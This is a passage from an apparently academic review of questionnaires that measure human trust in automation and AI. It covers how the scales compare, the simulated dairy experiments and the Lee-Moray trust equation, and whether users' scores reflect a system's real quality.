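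The new scales also differ in how they handle benevolence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used Choung and colleagues' 11-item scale from 2023, which has separate items for benevolence, integrity and competence. The estimated correlation between benevolence and integrity was 0.966, meaning participants hardly distinguished the two, so the researchers merged them into one factor. Sun and colleagues also ended up with a combined factor. *Mortal vs. Machine*, which introduces a scale for comparing trust in robots with trust in people, leaves benevolence out on the grounds that robots cannot have real goodwill and that many people stop answering when they reach such items. Instead, the scale has items on whether the robot or person weighs priorities as the user would.

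*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents a scale for language models that explicitly measures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, on the grounds that the two are different.

The table compares the main questionnaires. Examples in quotation marks are actual items, and the others describe what an item covers.

| Questionnaire | Items | What they cover | Example | Tested on | When people answer |
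|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | 25 | Reliability, competence, understandability, faith, attachment | Personal attachment to the system | 75 people | After use |
| Chancey and colleagues (2017) | 15 | Performance, process, purpose | Faith in the system in untried situations | 88 people in a simulated flight task | After use |
| Explainable AI trust scale (2018) | 8 | Mostly performance, with one item on wariness | Whether the system does better than a person | 1,485 people who watched videos of AI | After use or observation |
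| Körber (2019) | 19 | Performance, understanding, developers, general trust, experience | "The developers are trustworthy" | 152 people in two rounds | After use |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale (2019) | 9 | Risk, competence, benevolence | The chance of harmful consequences | 118 and 183 people | At any stage of a product's life |
| TOAST (2020) | 9 | Understanding, performance | How well the user understands the system | 331 people, civilian and military-affiliated | While the system is in use |
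| Larasati and colleagues (2025) | 16 | Influences on lay people's trust in medical AI | "I know what will happen the next time I use the system" | Members of the public | After reading a description |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index (2025) | 6 | Reasoned and emotional trust | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" (longer version) | 1,000 people in the US | In a general survey |
| Human-AI Trust Scale (2025) | Four factors | Emotion, competence, benevolence and integrity, risk | Emotional trust in the AI | 1,546 and 1,426 people in China and the US | In a general survey |

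Razin and Feigh recommend short, single-factor questionnaires during a task, because stopping to answer disrupts the work, and longer ones before or after it. Of the 12 most used questionnaires, they rate a 39-item one by McKnight and colleagues (2011) as the strongest and suggest Körber's as a shorter alternative.

### How much the questionnaires overlap

Razin and Feigh sorted the factors in 25 questionnaires into ten kinds and concluded that researchers from different fields are converging on the same picture of trust under different names. Different questionnaires have also used the same word, "reliance", for the belief that a system follows rules, the belief that it works consistently, and the intention to use it.

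By their count, 19 of the 25 questionnaires have a factor for the system's capability, 15 for whether it will support the user's goals, 12 for how well the user and system understand each other, and only 9 for whether it will keep to rules and norms. So two studies of trust probably both measured the belief that a system works well, but they may have little else in common.

The evidence that differently named factors share a structure is weaker. The reviewers sorted the factors themselves, and some were hard to place. Of the 29 relationships between factors that they examined, 15 came from a single source and only nine came from three or more. In seven of those nine, the results varied widely between sources.

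Researchers have also compared questionnaires by computer, using a method that represents words as points in space, with words used in similar ways close together. In 626 items from 46 questionnaires, "reliable" and "perform" were typical of questionnaires about automation, while "honest" and "cheat" were typical of those about people. Items about automation and online shopping were largely alike once the researchers removed words such as "robot" and "website". However, similar wording does not guarantee similar answers, and the method can pick up the wrong sense of a word. It put "degree", a common word in trust questionnaires, near "postgraduate".

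A better test is to give people two questionnaires and analyse the answers together. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) did this with the Jian scale and the one by Chancey and colleagues in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, and concluded that the two scales measure different things. Razin and Feigh report that the Jian scale correlates strongly with some questionnaires about performance, but strongly correlated measures are not necessarily interchangeable.

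Even the same pool of items may measure different things before and after people use a system. Cui and colleagues started with 21 items based on performance, process and purpose. Among people who had not used a system, 14 of the items formed two factors, while among people who had, 11 formed three, as Lee and See's theory predicts. Experience may explain the difference, but the first group also rated products not yet on the market, such as highly automated cars, while the second rated familiar ones, such as phone navigation.

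The choice of items can change a score considerably even if the person's opinion stays the same. Suppose the airport officer thinks her unit works well and would cope with new situations, is not suspicious of it, and has little idea how it works. On a scale from 1 to 7, she marks 6 for every favourable statement about its performance, 2 for every statement about understanding it, and 2 for being wary of it, which becomes a 6 after reversal. Averaging all the items in each questionnaire gives

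$$\text{TOAST: }\frac{5 \times 6 + 4 \times 2}{9} \approx 4.2$$

$$\text{Chancey and colleagues: }\frac{10 \times 6 + 5 \times 2}{15} \approx 4.7$$

$$\text{Explainable AI scale: }\frac{8 \times 6}{8} = 6.0$$

If three airports each used a different one of these questionnaires, their managers might conclude that officers at the third trusted the unit far more, even if all the officers had the same opinion of it.

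Two studies that cite the same questionnaire are not necessarily comparable either, because researchers often alter the questionnaires they borrow. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, measured trust with three of the Jian scale's 12 items, including "I can trust the responder". Its result is closer to the answer to a direct question about trust than to a full Jian score.

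A reader can therefore assume that two studies reporting "trust" measured the same thing only if they used the same items, about the same kind of system, at the same point in people's experience of it. When the questionnaires differ, agreement about direction is still informative. If trust fell after errors in both studies, people probably came to think less of the system's performance, since most questionnaires cover that. But a reader can't compare the size of the fall, or a score of 5 in one study with a 4 in the other, without checking the items.

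## Why the questionnaires serve evaluation better than design

The questionnaires differ in content, but most have the same form. People answer after using a system, researchers average the answers into one score or a few, and the wording is general enough to apply to almost any machine. This form suited laboratory experiments of the 1980s and 1990s, in which researchers studied when people let automation do a job and when they took over.

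### The simulated dairy

Automation turns plant operators into supervisors, who watch a process and take manual control when they think they should. In 1987, Muir published a theory of operators' trust in machines, adapted from the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of trust between people. In this theory, trusting a pump means, among other things, expecting it to do its job competently and responsibly. She later added the idea, from research on couples, that trust starts with predictability and ends with faith.

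Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the theory on people who operated a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment. In Lee's version, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurized, while hotter milk burns and cooler milk goes back to the vat. Operators adjust the steam by hand and can either set the pump rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

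The researchers altered the pump and its flow display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, a flow that was always wrong by the same proportion, or a flow that varied at random. The display was either accurate or had one of the same two kinds of error, which made nine versions of the plant. After every run, operators answered questions by marking a line from "not at all" to "extremely high". One question was "To what extent do you trust the pump?" Others were about the pump's competence, its predictability and the accuracy of its display.

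Muir and Moray found a high correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators left the work to automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. The less they trusted the automation, the more they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. The stages of trust developed in the opposite order to what Muir had expected, with faith the best predictor of trust at the beginning.

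Jieun Lee found a weaker link between trust and use. Among the nine students whose results counted, trust correlated at 0.31 with the share of time the pump spent in automatic mode, which means trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Three of the nine ran the plant entirely by hand, and three others never took the pump off automatic. On average the pump was in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation, or that the students lacked confidence in their own control of the pump.

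From their 1992 experiment with a similar plant, Lee and Moray derived an equation for how trust changes over time. Raeth and Reising (1998), in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, restate it. With the constants multiplied out, it is

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $T_t$ is the current trust rating, from 1 to 10, and $T_{t-1}$ is the previous rating. $F$ is the size of the fault, coded 0 for no fault and from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error. $P$ is performance as a percentage of the best possible.

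Suppose a plant has no faults and performs steadily at 80%. The operator's trust settles at about 9.1. If a 35% fault appears and performance stays the same, trust immediately drops to 6.2. If the fault then disappears, the next rating is 8.6, and trust takes several more runs to return to its old level. If the fault persists instead, trust falls towards 5.0.

Trust only partly explained when operators took manual control. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee also had operators rate their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. These high figures do not show how much trust contributed on its own. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, which the designer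 of a single controller can do little to change. Lee and Moray published an article under the same title in 1994.

### How the experiments shaped the questionnaires

In these experiments, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the plant because they had introduced the fault. They needed a number that would change when the fault appeared and that they could compare with what the operator did. A single rating after each run was enough. An operator's long description of what she disliked about the pump might have been more interesting, but the researchers could not have used it in an equation.

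The ratings also had to come from experience. In Jieun Lee's version, operators trained for at least eight sessions and could start the experiment only after scoring above 80% in four runs. Without this practice, their ratings would have reflected their confusion as well as the faults in the pump.

Muir and Moray asked about the pump, with separate questions on its response and its display. Jian and colleagues later wrote about "the system" because they wanted a scale for automated systems of any kind. A researcher who wants to know whether explanations raise trust can give the same twelve statements to users of a medical program and users of an autopilot. But the answers no longer refer to any particular part of the machine.

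Evaluators outside research have similar requirements. Wojton and colleagues developed TOAST, a nine-item military questionnaire, because there was no standard measure of trust in automated systems. Heather Wojton, the lead author, heads a team at the Institute for Defense Analyses that helps national security organisations evaluate military programmes. An evaluator usually has a finished system and a limited number of operators, and must decide whether the system is ready. A short, standard questionnaire suits this job well. If operators give the new system much lower scores than the one it would replace, the evaluator has a reason to investigate before it enters service.

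TOAST's separate scores for understanding and performance can also help designers decide where to look for problems. Operators who rate the system's performance highly but their own understanding low may need training or a clearer display. Wojton and colleagues mention better interface design as one use of their findings.

### What a design team could do with a score of 4.2

A design team, by contrast, does not know what is wrong with its system and wants users' answers to help it find out.

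Designers make many important decisions before there is a system to use. The team behind a new airport checkpoint unit, for example, has to choose which photographs to train the face-matching software on, how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and what the officer sees when the software is unsure. No officer has used the unit yet. The team could give officers a mock-up and a questionnaire, but the officers would be rating a unit they had to imagine. By the time they can rate a working one, some of these decisions will be expensive to reverse.

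Suppose the team does have a working prototype, and the officers who try it give it an average of 4.2 out of 7 on the Jian scale. The team can't tell whether this is a bad score, because the scale has no pass mark. Given the scale's positive bias, 4.2 may be worse than it looks. The team can't just aim for 7 either, since that might mean overtrust. It could have the same officers rate the unit they use now. If the current unit gets 5.1, the team knows that the officers trust the prototype less. This is a useful evaluation, but the team still has to find out why they trust it less.

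The team could then look at the average for each statement. Suppose "The system is dependable" has the lowest, at 3.1. The officers may have marked it down because the unit keeps rejecting men who have grown beards, or because the unit freezes for ten seconds whenever a passport jams. The first problem would fall to the people who train the software, and the second to the maker of the document reader. Or the officers may have heard from colleagues about an audit of the old unit, in which case the prototype may need no change. To find out, the team would have to talk to the officers, watch them work or read the log of failed matches, and it could have done any of these without knowing the score.

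Lee and Moray's equation shows the same difficulty. It predicts trust from the size of a fault and the level of performance, but nobody can work out the fault from the trust rating alone. A steady rating of 5.0 could come from a plant with a 35% fault that performs at 80%, or from one with no fault that performs at 44%.

More specific questions do not always solve the problem, because users may not know where a fault lies. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component. In Jieun Lee's experiment, random errors in the display lowered overall trust to about 75 out of 100, from about 83 with an accurate display. But when operators rated the pump's control and its display separately, neither rating differed significantly between versions of the plant. With nine operators, the experiment could easily have missed a real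 difference. Still, nine of the original twelve said they had noticed errors, but they could not explain how errors in control differed from errors in the display.

Even if the team finds the cause, the average score is a blunt way to check the repair. Suppose the freezing was to blame and, once the team has fixed it, officers rate two of the twelve statements a full point higher. The average rises by only about 0.17. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly

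$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

officers in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, $n$ is about 560. If the same officers rate both versions and their two scores correlate at 0.7, about 170 officers would be enough in total. Few teams could find that many for every revision, and they could confirm that the unit no longer freezes by jamming a few passports.

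The team would also need questions that fit its field. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that different professions value different things in a system. Intelligence analysts might care most about the quality of the data, and airport security staff about the quality of decisions at the checkpoint. An analyst and a security officer could both rate "The system is reliable" a 3 but have different complaints.

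### Whether the questionnaires were meant for designers

Salehi and colleagues write that existing trust questionnaires were "mainly designed for research or technology evaluation purposes", not for developing technology or for everyday operations. This claim helps make the case for MAST, the checklist for designing and rating AI systems that they were studying. They do not check the claim against each questionnaire, and some of the questionnaires' history is evidence against it.

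Muir's 1987 paper was called *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*. In 1996, Muir and Moray suggested that trust ratings could help to "predict and optimize" how people and automation divide work, and deciding how to divide it is part of design.

Raeth and Reising tried to put this idea into practice for the US Air Force. They adapted Lee and Moray's equation to predict how far a pilot would trust the automation at each moment of a flight, and so how much work the pilot would hand over to it. They went well beyond the dairy study by adding a term for danger and extending the fault scale to complete failure, and they admitted that they had no experimental data to support the extension. In their simulation of a three-hour attack mission with two faults, an experienced pilot's predicted trust fell to 46% of the maximum after the first fault and 45% after the second.

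This applies research based on trust ratings to design, though Raeth and Reising had not yet tested the model with pilots. The designers wanted to adjust the workload to the pilot's trust, and they treated all faults as equally important. The model would help the automation take on less work when a pilot had lost trust in it, but it would not show an engineer which part to repair.

Jian and colleagues wrote that a good measure of trust would help "researchers or designers of computerized systems" predict how much people would use those systems. They also hoped their scale would help show how a system's characteristics affect trust. A designer could test this by building two versions of a system that differ in one feature and comparing their trust scores. But she would have to think of the feature herself, and the comparison would be an experiment much like Muir and Moray's.

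The best counterexample is the Human-Computer Trust Scale, the nine-item questionnaire on risk, competence and benevolence. The OECD catalogue describes it as the result of ten years' work towards an instrument that would "facilitate the design of trustworthy technologies". In *Trust in Technology*, Sousa, Martins and Cravino (2021) built the scale into TrustedUX, an online tool for designers and others with no training in trust research. The user sets up a survey, and the tool collects the answers and reports an overall score and results for each part of the scale.

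Three people tried the tool on products of their choice. One, a designer, surveyed users of Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker. It scored 60.8%, which the designer considered low, although it corresponds to an average of 3.0, the middle of a five-point scale. The weakest part was perceived risk, and the designer concluded that the speaker should give more visual cues of its trustworthiness. If the speaker did put its users' privacy at risk, these cues might make them feel better without making them safer.

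Another participant, who worked in business development, surveyed 78 people about HOIA, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app. About half had poor or very low trust in it, partly because they doubted that it could slow the spread of the virus. The results led the participant to redesign a trial version of the app with help from design experts. The paper does not report a second survey of whether people trusted the new version more, or any test of whether it was better at slowing the virus.

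All three products already had users, including WhatsApp, which a student chose. So even a tool made for designers was used to evaluate existing products, although in one case a redesign followed. People who tried the tool found it simple to use but hard to interpret, and one thought it suited academics better. Sousa and colleagues themselves say that it does not explain why people trust or mistrust a product, and that participants struggled to turn its results into design recommendations.

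Salehi and colleagues are therefore more convincing about what the questionnaires do well than about what their makers intended. Researchers have hoped to help designers since 1987, and the scores do help a team compare versions or predict how much people will use a system. A questionnaire with separate parts can also narrow the search for a problem, as the HOIA survey did when it found that people doubted the app's competence. But the survey could not show whether the app was failing to trace contacts or people did not know how well it worked, and a designer would need to know which before deciding whether to change the software or how it is explained.

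## The case that scores from experienced users say something about the system

People who doubted HOIA had no way of checking whether it slowed the virus. An airport officer who has put 300 travellers a day through the same unit for two years is much better placed to judge it. She has seen how it handles new beards, twins and worn-out passports, and if it worked badly, she would probably know. Fifty officers like her would have seen several million checks between them, in conditions that a test with volunteers may never reproduce. Their manager should be able to learn something about the unit from their answers to a trust questionnaire.

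The argument is that a better system gives its users more successes and fewer failures, that this experience shapes their trust, and that a valid questionnaire records that trust. Users can be wrong about some things, as long as better systems get higher scores on average.

Trust ratings seem to follow how accurate people think a system is. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants looked at 15 predictions by an AI system, rated their trust in each one and estimated its accuracy. Trust and estimated accuracy correlated at 0.87. But the estimates were guesses, and people can trust a prediction they wrongly believe is accurate.

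### Scores from written scenarios

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports four experiments in which the researchers controlled how good the AI was. In each of the first two, 270 people in the United States read a short scenario about one AI system and then filled in the Jian scale. Half read a favourable version and half an unfavourable one. The first experiment varied the system's performance, and the second varied its integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals.

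One scenario was about an AI assistant on a website for comparing phone plans. In the low-performance version, the reader had taken the assistant's top suggestion and then had six months of poor reception and too little data. In the low-integrity version, companies had paid to appear at the top of the list, and the reader had ended up paying more than she needed to. In both favourable versions, the top suggestion was the best plan.

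The researchers also wanted a questionnaire short enough to repeat during a task. They kept three items, about confidence in the AI, its reliability and being able to trust it, chosen for how strongly they correlated with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the AI. They then ran the phone-plan scenarios again with new groups of 182 and 180 people. About half of the people answered the full scale and half the short one.

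The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the gap between them in standard deviations. The last two columns show the share of variance in people's intention to use the AI that a statistical model explained, first without the trust score and then with it. In both cases, the model included which version people had read, their age, gender and education, and their general tendency to trust people and machines.

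| What varied | System and scale | Unfavourable version | Favourable version | Gap | Explained without score | Explained with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Self-driving car, 12 items | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 | 35% | 77% |
| Performance | Phone-plan assistant, 12 items | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 | 42% | 73% |
| Performance | Medical diagnosis app, 12 items | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 | 64% | 88% |
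| Integrity | Self-driving car, 12 items | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 | 32% | 70% |
| Integrity | Phone-plan assistant, 12 items | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 | 54% | 74% |
| Integrity | Flight booking app, 12 items | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 | 49% | 80% |
| Performance | Phone-plan assistant, 12 items (new sample) | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 | 54% | 80% |
| Performance | Phone-plan assistant, 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 | 63% | 85% |
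| Integrity | Phone-plan assistant, 12 items (new sample) | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 | 58% | 76% |
| Integrity | Phone-plan assistant, 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 | 51% | 88% |

These gaps are very large for psychology. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 1.9 means that a randomly chosen reader of the favourable version would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the unfavourable one about 91% of the time.

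The figures for intention are weaker evidence than they look, because people rated their trust and their intentions in one sitting, about a service they had only imagined. One of the intention items was "I would follow the system's recommendation", and someone who has just marked 6 for "I can trust the AI assistant" is unlikely to disagree with it.

The short form did about as well as the full scale. Its alpha was 0.97, high enough to suggest that the three items are nearly the same question. None of them is about integrity, yet scores fell about as far for the assistant with paid placements as for the one that recommended a bad plan. The paper counts this in the short form's favour, and it is an advantage for detecting that something is wrong. But the assistant with paid placements had recommended an overpriced plan, so people may have been marking it down partly for performance.

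Trust also depended on people's general attitude to machines, even among those who had read the same description. In the first experiment, a general tendency to trust machines correlated at 0.67 with trust in the well-performing car but only 0.15 with trust in the badly performing one. The other two systems showed the same pattern. The second experiment did not show this gap for the flight booking app, where the correlations were 0.45 and 0.46. It is therefore only a guess that a described failure leaves less room for prior attitudes, which would make a low score better evidence about the system than a high one. A tendency to trust other people made little difference in most comparisons.

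The main difficulty for the argument from experience is that the scenarios told people what was wrong. The low-integrity version included the sentence "You were not told that the first results were sponsored", which told readers something the customer in the story did not know. A real customer would have seen a list, picked the first plan and perhaps paid a little too much. Unless she compared prices later, she would have had no reason to score the assistant lower than an honest one.

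The researchers first ran a pilot study to confirm that the scenarios conveyed the differences in performance and integrity. This was sensible, because a scale can't register a difference that nobody has noticed, but the researchers were assuming that users can see how good a system is. The experiments show that the Jian scale registers quality people have been told about, but not that users detect flaws nobody has pointed out. The videos that Scharowski and colleagues used have the same limitation, because anyone could see that the failing chatbot was wrong.

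### When users can see the errors

The argument should work best when people use a system often, find out quickly whether it was right and can recognize its mistakes. The operators of the simulated dairy were in roughly this position. Many programmers are too, because code that doesn't work often fails as soon as they run it.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code. After a lecture, the students had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. Many evidently based their trust on the quality of the tool's code. By the end of the project, 39% said their trust had risen, and 57% of this group mentioned correct code as a reason. Another 37% said their trust had fallen, and 54% of them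 mentioned incorrect code as a reason.

The students all used Copilot for the same assignment, yet some students' trust scores rose and others' fell. Copilot may have given some students worse code than others, or the students may have had different standards. We can't tell which, because Shah and colleagues did not measure how much of each student's code was wrong. The average score across all 71 students is likely to be more informative about Copilot than any one student's score.

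Studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, give mixed results on whether failures lower drivers' trust. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on driver assistance, describes drivers who had heard nothing about the system's limitations. They learned of a limitation only after running into it, and the unexpected failures lowered their trust over time. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers understood the system better after it had failed but trusted it as much as before.

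Few studies have compared trust scores from repeated use with a system's actual reliability. *Designer Driving*, by Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, did so with 15 students who drove a simulator on ten days. The cruise control always worked for one group, malfunctioned on five days for another, and malfunctioned every day for the third, making the car accelerate suddenly once it passed 50 mph. After each session, the students answered Muir and Moray's trust questions on a five-point scale with "moderate" in the middle.

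Students with the reliable system began at around "moderate" and rose to "quite high" during the second half of the experiment. This fits the argument from experience, and a survey on the first day would not have shown it. However, the typical rating in the other two groups was also "moderate", even though one system failed twice as often as the other. The students whose car accelerated by itself every day never went below "moderate". Kazi and colleagues call this inappropriate trust.

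With so few students, the differences between the groups were statistically significant on only one day, and a runaway car in a simulator puts nobody in danger. But the failures were frequent and obvious, so if trust scores ever differ between faulty systems, they should have differed between these two.

### When errors are rare or hard to see

Frequent use is not enough if failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses and each person uses it 5,000 times a year. The chance that a given user sees no failure all year is

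$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 0.61$$

With a system that fails three times as often, the chance of seeing no failures is still about 0.22, so more than a fifth of its users would judge it from the same failure-free record as most users of the better system. If the two systems instead failed in 1% and 3% of uses, a typical user would see about 50 failures a year with the first and 150 with the second.

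Driver assistance is closer to the rare case. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) cites a survey of Tesla Autopilot users in which 62% had experienced at least one unexpected behaviour but only 14% had experienced two or more.

Their own survey compared 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance with 262 drivers who had never used either. Everyone rated their trust on items from the Jian scale and answered detailed questions about what the systems can and cannot do. Owners trusted the systems more but did not know significantly more about them. On the knowledge questions, where answering "I don't know" to everything would score 50%, owners averaged about 56% for each system and non-owners 53% and 55%. More than a third of owners wrongly believed that lane keeping assistance would steer them out of danger.

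Among non-owners, those who knew more trusted the systems less. Among owners, trust was unrelated to knowledge, although there were too few owners of lane keeping assistance for a firm conclusion about that system. The owners' trust may have come from months of trouble-free driving, which is evidence of quality on ordinary roads. They may also have trusted the systems before buying them, since people who distrust a feature are less likely to buy it. An owner who has never driven into low sun has not learned from experience how well lane keeping works in glare, and many owners answered the question about glare incorrectly.

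Experienced users can even forget limitations they once knew about. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust levelled off at a fairly high value after about three and a half hours of driving, but they tended to forget limitations that they had read about and not encountered. AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* found that drivers who started with little knowledge did not improve over six months, and some got worse.

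Other users rarely learn whether the system was right at all. They can still compare its answers with their own judgement, and for a skilled user this works better than one might expect. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives a formula for how often two independent judges agree on a yes-or-no question. If the user is right with probability $u$ and the system with probability $s$, the rate of agreement is

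$$A = us + (1-u)(1-s)$$

An officer who is right 90% of the time would agree with a 95% accurate system in 86% of cases and a 75% accurate system in 70%. She could notice that difference without learning who was right. A novice who is right 60% of the time would agree with the two systems in 59% and 55% of cases, and could easily miss the difference. This is a good reason to give more weight to scores from experts.

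But the formula assumes that the user and the system make their mistakes independently. At the airport, two siblings who look alike might fool both the officer and the unit. If a system makes exactly the same mistakes as a 90% accurate officer, they will agree every time, and she may think it perfect. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found a bias in this direction. People thought that decision aids with human-like errors were more accurate, useful and predictable than aids whose errors were unlike those of humans.

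Researchers can compare people's views of tornado warnings with records of actual errors, although the research measured perceived accuracy rather than scores on a trust questionnaire. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, describe the conventional view that errors undermine the credibility of warnings, but call existing research on how people respond to accuracy inconclusive. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked residents of the southeastern United States how often warnings were false alarms. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates in their counties, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Although these residents had lived with the warnings, they may find it hard to tell a false alarm from a correct warning, because they can see no tornado in either case if the real one passes ten miles away.

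Harm to other people is harder still for users to notice. Suppose a bank's software recommends which loan applications to refuse. A loan officer eventually learns which accepted customers failed to repay, so those errors can lower her trust, but she never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. If the software wrongly refused twice as many applicants, she could use it daily for ten years and have no reason to change her score.

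## The case that a score describes the user and not the system

The loan officer can answer every item honestly and still give unfair software a high score, because her trust depends on the errors she gets to see. Sceptics generalize from cases like hers. A system's properties produce signs that a user may notice. She interprets them, estimates how trustworthy the system is, comes to trust it more or less, and marks numbers on a form. Error can enter at every step, and a reader can't tell from the numbers whether it has.

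Even if every step works fairly well, the losses add up. Suppose the system's quality correlates at 0.8 with the signs users see, the signs at 0.8 with users' estimates, the estimates at 0.8 with trust, and trust at 0.9 with the questionnaire score. If each step depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.46$$

Quality would then account for about 21% of the variation in scores (0.46²). A researcher who checked only the last step, from trust to score, would find that the questionnaire worked very well.

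Averaging over many users removes only some of the error. One airport officer may mark a unit down because she is in a bad mood, and another may mark it up because he likes gadgets. In an average of fifty officers, these quirks mostly cancel out. But if none of the fifty can see wrongful acceptances, the average leaves them out too. Suppose officers' private errors and the error they all share each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The total error is then

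$$\text{one officer: }\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41 \qquad \text{fifty officers: }\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{50}} \approx 1.01$$

and no number of officers would bring it below 1.

### How users form an estimate

Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model is the fullest account of how people get from a system's properties to an opinion of it. They adapted it from psychologists' work on how people judge each other. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may decide the stranger is an extravert, although nobody can see extraversion itself.

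In the model, the accuracy of the estimate depends on four conditions: relevance, availability, detection and utilization. The photographs a vendor used to train a face-matching unit, for example, are relevant because a unit trained mostly on young faces may do badly with old ones. But the vendor may not make information about them available, or may put it behind a faint link that no officer detects. An officer who does read it still has to utilize it by working out what it implies for the travellers in her queue. If any of these conditions fails, her estimate can be wrong.

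Even people with good information may weigh it badly. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which lay people gave more weight to a few of their own experiences than to large-scale tests. In other research, early errors influenced people's judgments more than later ones. Two officers who saw the same ten errors in a different order might therefore give the unit different scores.

Users also differ in what they want. In the model, each user has a list of requirements and ticks those the system meets, crosses out those it fails and leaves the rest blank. Schlicker and colleagues define a system's actual trustworthiness as the list a user would produce if she could assess every requirement perfectly. An officer who cares about travellers' privacy and one who cares only about speed could disagree about a system's trustworthiness even if both were fully informed. So even an error-free score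 would describe how well the system suits the person who gave it.

In the model, how much a user trusts the system also depends on how inclined they are to trust in general. People start to trust when the ticks on the list pass a threshold, and the threshold is lower for those who are more inclined to trust. Two officers with identical lists can therefore give different answers to "I can trust the system". The blanks are also a problem, because a scale from 1 to 7 has no obvious place for "I don't know".

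Much of what users believe about a system comes from other people, such as the maker, a certification body or a colleague. Their assessments save time but may be incomplete or false. Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A vendor might tell an airport only its unit's overall accuracy, and managers might pass that figure on to every officer. If the officers agree that the unit is good, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their opinions all have the same source.

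The model is a theory, and Schlicker and colleagues present no data of their own. They acknowledge that its concepts are hard to measure and that people may not know which signs influenced them. Scores can still be informative under the model. The operators of the simulated dairy could see relevant signs and knew how to read them, so their trust should have followed the quality of the pump, and it largely did.

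### What users usually cannot see

Users may also not notice that a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a system recognizes the skin cancer melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both want at least 90% accuracy, the first should conclude that the system meets their standard and the second that it doesn't.

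Their doctor might not notice the difference. If 10 of every 100 patients have dark skin, the system is right 93.5% of the time overall. It makes about two errors among those ten patients, when it would make half an error on average if it were as accurate as it is on light skin. The doctor would need to see many more patients, keep a record and learn the correct diagnoses before she could be confident that the gap was real. If she fills in a trust questionnaire before then, her score will mostly reflect how well the system works on light skin.

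Security is even harder to judge from use. According to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, computer scientists count resistance to malicious attacks among the main characteristics of trustworthy AI. But a system that any competent attacker could fool works normally until someone attacks it, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the weakness. Using the system at the checkpoint also didn't reveal that the vendor had access to passengers' images.

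Published test results can fill some of these gaps, but they can also mislead. The same review lists overlap between training data and test data as a common pitfall. A system tested on examples it has already seen will look more accurate than it is, and a user who trusts the published figure is not being unreasonable. Results also go out of date. If a virus mutates, software for detecting it may become less accurate even if the software stays the same. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving test results an expiry date.

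### Experiments that raised trust but not quality

If the sceptics are right, researchers should be able to raise people's trust in a system without improving it. Several experiments have done something close to this, although they measured different things.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers. The researchers had language models answer questions on specialist subjects and trivia, then write varying explanations for the same answers. People estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

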